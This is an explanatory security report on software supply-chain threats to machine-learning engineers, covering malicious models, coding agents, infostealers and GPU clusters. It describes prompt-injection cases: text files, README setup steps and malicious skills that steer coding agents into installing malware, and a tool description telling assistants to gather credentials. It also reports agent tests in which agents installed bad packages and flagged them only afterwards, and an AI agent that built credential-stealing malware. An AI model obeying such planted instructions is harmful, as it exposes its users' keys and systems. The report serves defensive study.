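But the attackers didn't need a model file to run their code. According to OSV's *MAL-2025-5094* (2025), the package loaded the file when a program imported the package, and by then the package could already have done anything the user could. ReversingLabs thinks the attackers hid their code in the model because most security tools didn't yet look for malware in model files. The victims never chose to load a model, so advice about trustworthy model repositories would not have helped them. This is at least as much a case of a malicious package as of a malicious model.

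Searches of model repositories have also found few malicious models. Pradhan and colleagues cite one search that found 91 among about 760,000 models and another that found 14 among 12,793. Some of the known examples are researchers' demonstrations. When DITTO used the other language model, the 24 malicious files it missed were all obvious proofs of concept, such as files that only print a message.

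A more recent campaign seems to have harmed mainly its own operator. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes how, in November 2026, an AI agent published a fake Llama model that stole credentials, partly through custom Python files. The malware first ran on the machine where it was made and posted the agent's own keys online. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the campaign's repositories the same day, and JFrog, which discovered the campaign, found no real victims.

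### Whether the danger is exaggerated

Security companies and academics have arguably given malicious model files far more attention than attackers have. The malicious litellm releases of March 2026 had over 70 times as many downloads as the fake Alibaba packages, and they stole cloud keys instead of Git settings. Engineers download enormous numbers of pickle models, yet no well-documented theft on a similar scale has come from a public model file. A team with one afternoon to spend on security should probably set up lock files and a cooldown first.

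As with research code, some attacks may go unreported. Scanners catch the malware they recognise, and Liu and Meng's results suggest that a careful attacker could evade them. But this argument is only about what could happen, and it could be made even if there were no evidence of such attacks.

A stronger reason to take precautions is that they require so little effort. An engineer who can choose between safetensors and pickle loses nothing by choosing safetensors, and weights-only mode is already on in current versions of PyTorch. When that mode blocks a file, the engineer can open it in a disposable container without keys or network access and save the weights as safetensors. The copy contains only numbers, so colleagues can load it normally. Even if attacks are rare, spending a few minutes on the conversion is worthwhile for a model that a team will use for months.

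### Checkpoints from colleagues

Public scanners never check most of the model files that engineers load at work. A team that trains its own models saves checkpoints every few hours, usually to shared storage, and its members routinely load each other's files. Hugging Face scans only the files people upload to it, and the studies of popular models don't cover these private files.

Checkpoints are also more likely than finished models to need full pickle. To continue an interrupted training run, a program needs the weights, the optimizer's state (running figures that determine how the next step changes the weights), the position in the dataset and various settings. Some of these may be objects that weights-only mode won't load. An engineer who gets an error when loading a colleague's checkpoint will probably turn the mode off, because they know who made the file.

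A checkpoint from a trusted colleague can still be malicious. An intruder who has taken over one team member's account can replace a checkpoint in any folder that the account can change, and everyone who later loads it in full pickle mode runs the intruder's code under their own account. In explaining why PyTorch changed its default, mikaylagawarecki cited an attack of this kind inside ByteDance, in which an intern put malicious code in model checkpoints. Training programs often load the latest checkpoint automatically after a crash, so the code may run without anybody opening the file.

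Teams can avoid most of this risk by changing how they save checkpoints. They can put weights and the optimizer's numbers in a safetensors file and settings in a plain text format such as JSON, leaving little that needs pickle. If a program still needs a few special types, its developers can approve those types by name and leave weights-only mode on. Teams can also run an open-source scanner such as PickleScan on shared storage, where old checkpoints may remain for years after the people who made them have left.

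## Coding agents that install and run software for the engineer

So far Ruth has installed every package and opened every file herself. She could instead ask a coding agent to get the code in the paper's repository running. The agent would read the instructions, install whatever was missing, run the setup script and try again when something failed, perhaps while she was at lunch.

An agent that works like this can use the engineer's files, tokens and network access, and it chooses for itself what to install and run. An ordinary package has the same access, but usually because a person decided to install it or software that depends on it. An outsider who wants that access only has to influence the agent's choices.

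Outsiders can take advantage of delegated authority in at least four ways, which need different checks.

| What the agent does | What the attacker prepares | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Picks a bad package | A package that looks useful | The package's code and everything it depends on |
| Installs a package whose name it invented | A package under a name that models tend to make up | Whether the package is the one the project needs |
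| Follows instructions hidden in a repository | Text in a file that the agent will read | Where each instruction came from |
| Uses a malicious skill | An add-on that the engineer installs on purpose | The skill's files and whatever they download |

### Whether agents install more and people read less

The evidence is mixed on whether agents install more packages than people do. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to public projects. Only 1.3% added a new dependency, and 75% of those specified a version. Singla, Çakar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making*, counted 53,277 dependency changes in 33,596 proposals from the same collection, and 45% of the dependency changes were additions. The two results are hard to reconcile, though a few proposals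 that changed long lists of packages could explain part of the gap. Neither study counted packages that an agent installs while working but never proposes to keep, which matter just as much on a workstation.

Singla and colleagues also found that agents chose software versions with known flaws in 2.46% of cases, compared with 1.64% for people. A fixed version was available for 87% of the flawed versions the agents chose. The researchers don't know whether the agents and people were doing similar work, so this is weak evidence that agents are more careless.

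A coding agent can install software without anyone reading the command first. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, argue that installing strangers' software has been survivable partly because people pause before pressing enter and may notice an odd name or address. Some agents ask for approval before each command, but an engineer who wants to leave the agent unattended will switch that off. Bagmar and Saraf did not test any people, so nobody knows how much protection the pause gave.

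### When an agent picks a bad package

On 28 February 2026, a commit that listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as co-author added malware to an experimental cryptocurrency-trading program. Pezo (2026), in *Claude adds malware to crypto agent*, traces the malware to a toolkit for cryptocurrency developers. The toolkit contained no malicious code itself but depended on a second package that stole secrets from the machine. Whenever npm removed the second package, the attackers published a replacement and made the toolkit depend on it, so the toolkit kept its good reputation. Later versions of the malware copied entire projects, including their source code.

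Pezo attributes the campaign to a North Korean group and suspects that the group wrote the packages' boastful descriptions to appeal to coding agents. This is plausible because attackers can test a description on a model before publishing it, which they can't do with a particular engineer. But the co-author line doesn't show whether the model found the toolkit itself or a person asked for it.

### Names that models invent

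Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Installing one usually fails, but if an attacker has registered the invented name, the installer fetches the attacker's package, a trick known as slopsquatting.

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) repeated a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, which had tested 16 models from 2023 and 2024. In that study, 5.2% of the packages mentioned by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. In April 2026 Churilov gave the same programming questions to five newer models and later checked the package names in their answers against PyPI and npm.

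| Model | Invented names, share of all package mentions | Share of Python package mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 4.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 5.13% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 5.64% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 5.51% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 5.95% |

The open model, DeepSeek, had caught up with the commercial ones, but the best score had barely changed in two years. All five models invented 104 of the same names, so an attacker who registers one could reach users of several companies' products.

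Attackers don't seem to have done this much. Of the 2,282 invented names, someone registered 25 (1.1%) within about six months. At least one of these packages contained malware, two were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the other 22. If the models suggest the registered names about as often as the rest, roughly one package mention in 2,000 would lead to a newly registered package, and many of those may be harmless. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had contained malware before the package indexes removed it.

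These figures come from models answering questions, whereas an agent can look up a package name before installing it. In a small test by Bagmar and Saraf, seven models had to identify the package a project needed from its code alone, and all of them got it right every time. The test was easy because the package, Celery, is well known.

Checking that a package exists on PyPI may not be enough when engineers run small models on their own machines. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) finds that half of the package names such models invent already exist there as low-quality packages or lookalikes, and these would pass the check. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that models also invent code repository addresses and skill names, some of which outsiders can register.

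### Instructions hidden in a repository

A language model receives the engineer's request and the project's files as text, and it has no fully reliable way to distinguish instructions from other text. A sentence in a README can therefore change what an agent does. anoni.net's *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) summarises a real attempt that the security company Forever Security described in October 2026. A text file in a Downloads folder contained instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package.

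The instruction can look harmless. Bagmar and Saraf built ordinary-looking Python projects whose setup files led to a bad package, then asked agents to install everything and check that it worked. They tested nine combinations of a model and a harness, the program that runs the model's commands and decides when to ask for permission. An agent passed only if it avoided or flagged the problem before installing anything. The table shows the combined results for all nine.

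| What the project's files led to | Runs in which the agent passed |
|---|---|
| An obviously misspelled package name | 268 of 270 |
| A plausible variant of a real name, such as one without its hyphen | 217 of 270 |
| An unknown package index on an outside website | 30 of 90 |
| An extra package index mentioned only inside the list of requirements | 25 of 90 |
| A version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 |
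| An unrelated package recommended by an error message | 90 of 90 |

The agents spotted bad package names well but rarely questioned where a package came from. Bagmar and Saraf suspect this is because security advisories often discuss misspelled names, while many companies legitimately use extra package indexes. The agents distrusted an installation command in an error message but often accepted one in the project's own documents.

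The harness mattered as much as the model, so a company can't judge an agent's safety by its model alone. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected an unknown index on the local machine in all 10 runs under Claude Code, which pauses before running a command, but in only 9 of 30 under GitHub's Copilot command-line tool. Claude Sonnet 4.6, given an index on an outside website, rejected it in every run under Copilot and in none under Claude Code.

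Many warnings also came too late. Agents installed a wrongly named package in 91 runs and pointed out the mistake afterwards in 68 of them. If the package had been malicious, the attacker's code could already have run by then.

A repository can sometimes attack the harness without misleading the model. In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) found flaws in Claude Code that let a project's settings files run commands and steal the user's Anthropic key when someone opened the project. They reported the flaws to Anthropic and worked with its security team. A more sceptical model would not have prevented the attack, which is much like editor tasks that start when an engineer trusts a folder.

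### Malicious skills

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an engineer installs to teach an agent a task. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, so a malicious one doesn't look out of place.

The largest known case involved copies of the skills for Paperclip, a popular AI tool. According to Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, an attacker copied the whole project in July 2026 under a very similar name. The copied skills, still harmless, appeared on skills.sh, a public registry, on 5 July. On 11 July the attacker added a setup guide that told agents to download and run an infostealer. By 2 August the registry showed more than 1.7 million total installs of the copied skills.

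As with package downloads, that number is a poor measure of how many people the attacker harmed. It combines installs of several skills that referred to one another, and it includes installs made while the skills were clean. The main skill files described genuine tasks, and the agent opened the setup guide only if it needed to install or start Paperclip. Someone whose agent never opened the guide was exposed but not compromised.

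The same attacker also put two malicious packages on PyPI. Defenders spotted one in under two hours and the other within an hour, while the skills stayed up for three weeks after turning malicious. Evidently nobody was monitoring the skill registry as effectively as researchers monitor PyPI. The companies hosting the skills removed them within 12 hours of Zenity Labs' report.

Estimates of how many skills are malicious vary widely. The security company ESET examined about 900,000 and judged more than 3,000 malicious, or roughly one in 300, according to Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026). Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the skills it analysed soon after the launch of the agent OpenClaw, according to Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. ESET's sample is far larger and probably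 closer to what an engineer would meet today. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026) reports that the most common technique among 157 confirmed malicious skills was downloading and running outside scripts, and that stealing credentials was third.

Attackers have also used other kinds of agent add-on. On 29 October 2026, Cursor's marketplace served a tampered version of the Claude Code extension for about 11 hours. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the extension gathered information about the machine and tried to open a connection that would let an outsider in. *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes fake programs for connecting agents to cryptocurrency exchanges. Their malware started before the agent used the program, so watching the agent's actions would not have helped.

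### Malware that looks for agents

Some malware gets in by another route and then searches the machine for coding agents, possibly to steal the keys the agents use to reach AI services. *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (Coker, 2026) reports Symantec's warning that new versions of the Aoki infostealer take keys and tokens from several assistants, including Claude and Gemini. The infostealer in the Paperclip case checked 127 locations on Mac and Linux machines, including the settings of AI coding tools.

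Other malware changes an agent's settings. The security company Tenable describes two related worms, Mini Shai-Hulud and Miasma, that search the home folder for the settings of known AI tools. Claude Code and Gemini's command-line tool can both run a chosen command at the start of every session, a feature engineers use for routine setup. The worms add their own command, so the malware starts again whenever the engineer opens the agent. Deleting the package that carried the worm would not remove that command.

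SANDWORM_MODE, a worm analysed by the security company Socket, collects keys for nine AI providers and adds a malicious tool to any of several assistants it finds, according to SC Media. The tool's description contains instructions for the assistant to gather login keys and cloud credentials and pass them along. An engineer cleaning up after an infection therefore needs to check every agent's settings and list of tools, and replace its keys.

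### Whether an agent can do the checking instead

The opposite view is that agents should make engineers safer. An agent can read every file in a repository and look up every package, which an engineer would find tedious. It can also work in a disposable container that an engineer would find inconvenient.

When Claude Opus 4.8 refused the unknown package index in Bagmar and Saraf's tests, it had first downloaded the package without installing it, unpacked it and found code that would send secrets out. Few engineers would do that for a routine install. Claude Sonnet 4.6 installed the same package without checking it first, but when the researchers then asked for a quick security review, it found the problem in all 10 runs.

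Asking a coding agent to check packages beforehand helps if the request covers the relevant problem. Three OpenAI models never caught the extra index in the requirements list until they were told to examine where packages came from, after which they caught it 93% of the time. The same request did not help with catching versions that had known flaws. A request to check versions raised Sonnet's score on one flawed package from 2 in 10 to 10 in 10.

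An agent that doesn't tire can still be inattentive. When the researchers gave the agents a list of 377 misspelled packages, the agents passed in only 44 of 90 runs, far worse than they did with a single obvious misspelling.

An ordinary program that checks each installation before it starts is more dependable. Bagmar and Saraf wrote one, about 400 lines long, that checks a package's name, age, source and known flaws. It caught 10 of the 11 attacks they tried and wrongly blocked 5 of the 1,000 most popular PyPI packages. It missed only a package that an error message recommended, and every agent had refused to install that one. They designed the program with these attacks in mind, so it would probably do worse against new ones.

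Running a skill in isolation can also reveal behavior that reading it does not. Zenity (2026) offers a free service that has a live agent use a skill in a sealed environment containing fake credentials and records what happens. But a test of the Paperclip copies on 5 July would have found nothing wrong, so an engineer should keep using the exact copy that passed and test any update before accepting it.

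The optimistic view holds best when the agent works in a container with one project and no valuable keys, can install only from the company's mirror, and cannot switch off the check that runs before each install. The network should enforce the mirror restriction, because an agent may forget a written rule or follow a README that contradicts it. In that setting, the agent's diligence is helpful but not essential, and its mistakes do little damage.

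Engineers are most exposed when the agent runs under their own account with approvals switched off. Requiring approval gives only limited protection, because the engineer sees the command but not everything in the files it uses. For example, a request to install a project's requirements looks the same whether or not the requirements file points to a stranger's package index.

Even in a container, an agent usually needs a key for its AI service. A separate key with a low spending limit would reduce the cost of a theft, and the engineer could revoke that key without disrupting other work.

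## Infostealers and long-lived cloud credentials on laptops

Attackers often use malicious packages, fake coding tests and tampered skills to get an infostealer onto an engineer's machine. A typical infostealer needs only a few minutes to copy the files where browsers and developer tools store secrets. The thief can then use those secrets from another computer, even after the malware is gone from the laptop.

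### What an infostealer takes

On most people's computers, the valuable things to steal are saved passwords and browser cookies, but an engineer's laptop holds more. Singh found that the malware in October's litellm release also collected SSH keys (files that log a user in to remote servers), cloud credentials, tokens for AI tools and the secrets of automated build systems. On a machine with a litellm proxy, it also took the AI providers' keys from the proxy's database. According to LiteLLM, the March malware also searched environment variables, where Ruth keeps her Hugging Face token.

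The table shows what such a thief could get from Ruth's laptop. An experiment tracker, such as Weights & Biases, is an online service that records the settings and results of each training run.

| What the thief copies | What it gives access to |
|---|---|
| Browser session cookies | Email, company chat and any other website where Ruth is still logged in |
| SSH key | The GPU servers she uses |
| Amazon key | Her team's cloud storage |
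| GitHub token | Private source code, and possibly the right to change it |
| Hugging Face token | Private models and datasets, and possibly the right to replace them |
| Experiment tracker key | Records of which training settings worked, and any files saved with them |

The tracker key gives access to a record of hundreds of runs, including the failures, which could save a competitor months of work. The key is easy to overlook because it can't be used to rent a GPU or open a server.

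### How a copied session gets past the second factor

When Ruth logs in to GitHub in her browser, she types her password and then confirms the login with a second factor, such as a code from her phone. GitHub then gives her browser a session cookie, a long random string that the browser sends with every later request. While the cookie is valid, GitHub treats those requests as hers and doesn't ask for the code again.

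An intruder who copies the cookie into another browser can continue Ruth's logged-in session. Some websites ask for a new login if the visitor's country or device suddenly changes, but an engineer can't count on that.

Tokens for command-line tools have the same weakness. In the October attack on LiteLLM, the intruder stole GitHub tokens that the company's engineers had obtained after passing a second-factor check. GitHub normally requires a fresh check before especially sensitive changes to an organisation or its repositories, but Jensen and Wang explain that this type of token is exempt, so the intruder could switch off the release repository's approval rules without being prompted for a code.

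SpyCloud, which sells monitoring for stolen credentials, says it recovered 8.6 billion stolen session cookies from criminal sources in a year. It describes them as live access, which is probably too strong, since many must have expired before anyone tried them.

### Bearer credentials and device-bound credentials

Anyone who holds a bearer credential, such as a session cookie or Hugging Face token, can use it. A program sends the credential to the service, which normally accepts it from any machine. Amazon keys and SSH keys work differently, because the laptop uses them to sign a request or login and never sends the key itself. But both are usually stored in ordinary files, and a thief who copies the file can sign as well as the owner can, so they are no safer than bearer credentials against an infostealer. A passphrase on an SSH key helps, unless the malware stays long enough to record the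 owner typing it.

A device-bound credential depends on a secret key that can't leave one piece of hardware, such as a chip in the laptop or a USB security key. The service sends a fresh challenge, the hardware signs it with the key, and the service checks the signature. Even if malware copied every file on the laptop, the thief still couldn't log in from elsewhere.

A long-lived credential works until someone revokes it, while a short-lived one expires within minutes or hours. Most short-lived tokens are still bearer credentials, so anyone who steals one can use it until it expires.

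| | Long-lived key | Short-lived token | Hardware-bound key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Ruth's two-year-old Amazon key | A one-hour token from a central login service | An SSH key on a USB security key |
| What a thief can do from another computer | Use a copy until someone revokes the key | Use a copy until it expires | Nothing, because the key can't be copied |
| What malware still on the laptop can do | Use the key or copy it again | Copy each new token | Ask the hardware to sign, unless each signature needs a touch |

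A hardware key used only for logging in doesn't protect the session afterwards. PyPI recommends such keys because they resist phishing, in which a fake website tricks someone into handing over a login. But if an engineer logs in to GitHub with a USB key and GitHub then gives her browser an ordinary cookie, an infostealer can take the cookie. The session can be tied to her laptop only if both the browser and the website support doing so.

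### Would a one-hour token have helped in October?

The malicious litellm release appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC on 21 October, and the attacker was trying out stolen Amazon logins by roughly 16:10.

Suppose Ruth installed the release and started Python at 11:45, and the malware immediately copied her two-year-old Amazon key. The key would still have worked at 16:10, the next morning and the next month, unless someone revoked it.

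Suppose instead that she had logged in through her company's central login service at 11:30 and received a token valid for one hour. The malware copies the token at 11:45, but it expires at 12:30, so it no longer works when the attacker tries it at 16:10.

This assumes that the malware stole only once, but the release's background program repeated the theft every hour. If Ruth kept working, her tools would probably have renewed the token several times, the last at 15:30. The background program would have copied the new token at 15:45, and that copy would have worked at 16:10. PyPI's removal of the release at 13:23 would not have stopped this, because the malware was already on her laptop. The malware could also download further code, which might have requested a fresh token whenever the attacker wanted one.

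Short-lived tokens therefore help a great deal if the malware runs once or someone removes it quickly, but much less while it is still running.

Temporary credentials on cloud servers can also be valid for several hours. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that on a rented cloud machine, the October malware requested the machine's role credentials from the cloud provider. These credentials let programs on the machine use other cloud services without a saved key. Given how long they can last, even the first copy might have worked that afternoon.

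If most stolen tokens expired within an hour, thieves could also adapt by writing programs that try each one as it arrives. An hour is long enough to do lasting damage if the token lets its holder create a new long-lived key. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) recommends a company-wide rule that blocks the creation of such keys in Amazon Web Services.

Even so, the attack on LiteLLM itself shows how much time a thief has to use credentials that don't expire. The exposed master key still worked after 136 days, and the two engineers' GitHub tokens still worked 11 days after the intruder stole them.

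### How many old keys are in use

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, studied thousands of its customer organisations and collected most of the data in September 2026. Of the Amazon user accounts with at least one active long-lived key, 30% had one that was more than three years old, up from 20% in 2023. The share on Google Cloud rose from about 17% to 29% over the same period. On Microsoft's cloud it reached about 17% in 2024 and has since fallen to about 13%.

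Datadog found in 2025 that 59% of Amazon accounts had a key more than a year old. In the 2026 data, 43% had keys created in the past year, which leaves 57% with an older one, so Ruth's two-year-old key is quite ordinary. However, many of these accounts belong to programs rather than people, and Datadog counted the keys in cloud accounts regardless of where copies were stored. The data is good evidence that companies rarely replace keys, but it can't show how many are on laptops.

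Accidentally published keys give some idea of how often developers write keys into plain files. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, counted 28.65 million new secrets in public GitHub commits in 2025, 34% more than the year before. Public commits grew by 43%, so there were slightly fewer leaks per commit. For AI services, however, GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 1,275,105 leaked secrets, up 81%, or about a quarter more per commit. This may be partly because GitHub's automatic check, which blocks uploads containing secrets it recognises, more often misses keys from newer companies. Machine-learning engineers probably use more of those companies' services than most developers do.

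The cloud security company Wiz found verified secrets on GitHub from 65% of the firms it examined on the Forbes AI 50, a list of leading private AI companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Leading AI Companies Found With Verified Secrets Leaks*. Wiz probably didn't count all 50, since 65% of 50 isn't a whole number. One company with no public repositories and only 14 members had leaked secrets, perhaps through its employees' own projects, while another with 60 public repositories had leaked none.

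Wiz searched more thoroughly than usual, covering projects' full histories, deleted copies and the logs of automated builds, according to SecurityWeek's *Many Forbes AI 50 Companies Leak Secrets on GitHub*. The 65% figure therefore includes keys that a casual visitor would not have seen, though a determined thief could have run the same search. Expert Insights' *Top AI Companies Are Leaking API Secrets On GitHub, Says Wiz* (2025) notes that the leaks included tokens for Hugging Face and Weights & Biases. Some of the leaks could have exposed private models and training data.

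### Infections on company and personal computers

SpyCloud says it recovered data from 13.2 million infostealer infections in 2025, with an average of 50 credentials from each. About 40% of the infections were on machines with antivirus or similar security software. SpyCloud can count only infections that succeeded, so this figure doesn't measure how often the software prevents them.

It also doesn't show how many of the machines were company laptops. Many people install antivirus on their home computers, so the 40% doesn't measure the share of managed devices, which an employer's IT staff configure and monitor. IT staff can spot and clean an infection on a managed laptop, but they may never learn of one on a home computer. An engineer who checks a training run from a home computer, or whose browser syncs saved passwords between machines, may have work credentials on both.

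Personal accounts on work laptops create a similar problem. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* finds that 67% of people who use AI services on company devices do so through accounts that don't belong to the company. If an infostealer takes the login to such an account, the employer can't revoke the login and may not know the account exists.

### What thieves do with the access

The October attacker was apparently preparing for LLMjacking, which means running AI models at a victim's expense. The name is recent, but the fraud resembles older ones in which thieves mined cryptocurrency on other people's servers.

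The thief first finds out which models the stolen credential can access, then either runs them or sells the access. Another possible motive, according to Datadog, is distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. Distillation takes an enormous number of questions, and a stolen account lets the thief ask them without paying or giving a real name. An AI company may be slow to notice the theft because its usual computing bill is already large and changes from week to week.

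The intruder's behaviour inside LiteLLM was consistent with this motive. Jensen and Wang found that the intruder searched several internal systems for more keys and mainly wanted tokens for AI providers' models. This suggests the intruder wanted to use AI models, with no sign of an interest in research.

Thieves don't always need an infostealer for this. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 3,000 litellm servers on the public internet, in which nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. On compromised servers, Wiz saw intruders search the running program for the master key and check which models were available, according to eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure*.

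Other thieves sell what they steal. SpyCloud says access to a company sells for about $700 for an ordinary account and $1,300 for an administrator's. The buyers are often ransomware gangs, who lock a company's files or threaten to publish them, then demand a ransom.

SpyCloud argues that infostealers lead directly to ransomware. The link is plausible, but the Verizon figures SpyCloud cites are poor evidence for it. Verizon found that 73% of ransomware victims had an infostealer infection or a credential leak in the year before the attack, half of them within the last 95 days. But in the same data, a typical small organisation had seven credential leaks a year and a larger one had 20. Seven leaks spread evenly over a year would be about 52 days apart, so a small organisation would usually have had a recent leak on any given date.

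Verizon's wider figures are more useful because they cover more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, reported by almost a hundred contributors including insurers, police forces and firms that investigate intrusions. Intruders first got in through stolen or misused credentials in 13% of breaches and through software flaws in 31%. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that this was the first time in the report's 19 years that credentials were not the most common way in. However, credentials played a part at some stage in 39% of breaches, so intruders who get in by another route often use stolen logins to go further. For example, an intruder who gets in through a malicious package can use the keys it finds on a laptop to reach systems that never ran the package.

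Nobody knows how much damage the October theft did to its victims. According to Martin, no affected organisation had publicly confirmed a breach as of 26 October.

### Why researchers keep keys in files

Much of machine-learning engineers' work makes a permanent key the simplest choice. Ruth's two-day training job may spend hours in the queue, and a one-hour token might expire before it begins. A permanent key in a settings file or environment variable works whenever the job starts and is still valid when the job saves its last checkpoint.

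Many researchers also use more than one cloud, perhaps because one provider gave them free credits and another had GPUs available that week. A central login service can cover several clouds, but only if someone sets up each one, and nobody is likely to do that for an account a researcher needs for a month. Academic projects may also involve people from several universities, each with its own login system, and the cloud account may belong to a professor who pays for it from a grant. Sending a collaborator a key takes a minute, but the collaborator may keep it after the project ends.

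Tools also encourage the habit. Much research code assumes that the engineer has a file containing an Amazon key. Datadog's figures on cloud-hosted AI services suggest that defaults matter a lot. Microsoft's cloud automatically creates long-lived keys for these services, and 97% of the organisations that use them leave the keys enabled. Nearly half of the organisations using Google's Gemini models have long-lived Gemini keys, compared with 17% for Amazon's Bedrock service. The three companies' customers may differ in other ways, but differences in carefulness probably don't explain such a large gap.

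Each of these problems can be at least partly solved. A cloud provider can give the server that runs Ruth's job its own identity, so that the job receives temporary credentials and renews them for as long as it runs. Ruth then doesn't have to copy a key from her laptop. Malware on that server could still request the same credentials, as it did in October, but the server's identity can be limited to one dataset and one folder for results, whereas Ruth's key gives access to all of her team's storage.

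Some automated build systems have already moved to short-lived credentials. Among Datadog's customers who use GitHub's build service with Amazon's cloud, 54% now rely on them entirely, up from 37% in 2024. An administrator can set this up once for a whole team. Moving every researcher's scripts off saved keys takes longer, and the people who have to do it also have paper deadlines to meet.

### Whether multi-factor login is enough

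Security advisers often recommend multi-factor login before anything else. An infostealer usually takes dozens of passwords, and a second factor makes most of them useless on their own. But Verizon found that only 23% of the suppliers it studied had fully fixed missing or badly configured multi-factor login on their cloud accounts, and SpyCloud reports that 37% of organisations had an administrator's cloud account with it turned off. A company with either gap should close it before worrying about session cookies.

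But multi-factor login protects only the login itself. A stolen cookie comes from a login that has already succeeded, and Ruth's Amazon key doesn't involve a login. A program signs a request with the key, and by default Amazon carries it out without asking for a second factor. Her company could require one for certain actions, but her overnight jobs would then stop and wait for a code while she slept.

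A company that relies on multi-factor login may also respond wrongly to an infection by changing only the engineer's password, which doesn't necessarily end open sessions or cancel tokens that tools have saved. Someone has to end the sessions and revoke the tokens and keys one service at a time, so it helps to have a list of the accounts the laptop could use before an infection happens. Instead of relying on such a list, LiteLLM assumed the intruder had taken every credential, and it temporarily removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation.

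The replacement keys should go onto a clean machine. If Ruth had created new keys on her infected laptop in October, the background program would have stolen those too within the hour.

A company can also restrict where its credentials work, for instance by refusing requests from outside its own network. Among Datadog's customers on Amazon, 55% have at least one rule that checks the network or account behind a request, up from 40% in 2025. Most of these rules protect individual storage areas, and only 2.3% of the organisations set such limits across all their accounts. A network rule covering Ruth's key would have stopped an attacker who tested it from another computer, but not one who sent the requests through her infected laptop. It would also have blocked Ruth whenever she rented GPUs from a new provider, until her company added that provider to the rule.

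## How an intruder moves through shared GPU servers and research clusters

An intruder who copies Ruth's SSH key can log in to her company's GPU servers as Ruth, which gives them one of about forty accounts. To get further, they must use that access to get into other accounts or machines, which is called lateral movement.

The intruder could move to another user's account, for example by altering a script that one of Ruth's colleagues runs. They could move to another machine, using a key they find on the first. Or they could become an administrator (root, on Linux), who can normally read and change everything on a machine. The clean-up depends on which of these happened. If the intruder only had Ruth's account, it may be enough to revoke her keys and check the files she could change. If they became an administrator, the company has to rebuild the server and assume the intruder copied every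 key and password anyone used on it.

### What separates users and what joins them

How far an intruder can move depends a lot on how the machines are set up. The table compares three common arrangements.

| | One GPU server in a lab | University cluster with a scheduler | Company container cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| What separates users | Accounts and file permissions | Accounts, file permissions and the scheduler's choice of machines | Containers, separate areas for each team, and rules on what each job may ask of the cluster |
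| What joins them | One operating system, the same GPUs and temporary folders | Login machines, common storage and common software | The kernel of each machine, the cluster's control service and its stored secrets |
| What an administrator of one machine can reach | Everything on the server | Possibly every machine and all the storage | Every container on that machine and the credentials inside them |

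On a lab's single server, file permissions (settings that determine who may read or change each file) are almost all that keeps one user out of another's files. Several people often have administrator rights, because somebody has to install drivers and no one is assigned to run the machine. An intruder who steals any of their logins controls the whole server.

A university cluster is more complex. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, divides such a system into four zones. Users connect through the access zone, their jobs run in the computing zone, their files are kept in the storage zone, and administrators run everything from the management zone, which ordinary users never need to enter. These divisions protect the system from its users, but file permissions and the operating system's own checks are often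 the only boundary between one user and another, according to the guidance.

Shared storage makes administrator (root) rights on one machine unusually powerful. The same folders appear on every machine in the cluster, and the storage servers mostly rely on each machine to verify which user is requesting a file. An administrator can pose as any user, so an intruder with administrator rights on one machine can request anyone's files. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, root on one compute machine may be equivalent to root on all of them.

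Companies are more likely to run training jobs in containers under Kubernetes. Kubernetes normally gives each job a token for accessing the cluster's control service, and whoever set up the cluster decides what the token permits. If the token allows reading the cluster's stored secrets, one malicious job can obtain the logins for unrelated services, as the litellm malware of March 2026 tried to do.

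### SSH keys that work on several clusters

In May 2020 intruders got into supercomputers in several European countries, mostly by using researchers' own logins. Davenport (2026), in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, describes the attack from the University of Bath, where he led the response. Bath's cluster, Balena, had 400 users, half of them students. British researchers usually start on a machine like Balena and work up to regional, national and European ones. The heaviest users get accounts on as many as they can.

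People who use several clusters often use SSH keys to avoid typing a password for each one. The user keeps a private key and puts a matching public key on every machine they want to log in to. If they also leave a copy of the private key on one cluster without a passphrase, an intruder there can log in to all the others. The intruder can find those machines using two files that Davenport calls "the answer to a villain's prayer". SSH keeps a list of the machines a user has visited, and many users have a second file that records which account name and key to use for each.

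SecurityWeek reported that ARCHER, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, stopped accepting logins on 11 May but let running and queued jobs continue. The next day, staff at Bath found that one account had onward access to Balena, the university's cluster. That evening, their system administrator saw no sign that an intruder had gained root. By the following afternoon, the administrator believed Balena had been compromised, and Bath took it offline for nine days. Another British centre reported that its intruder had used a hidden program to get root and had probably left a second one to alter logs.

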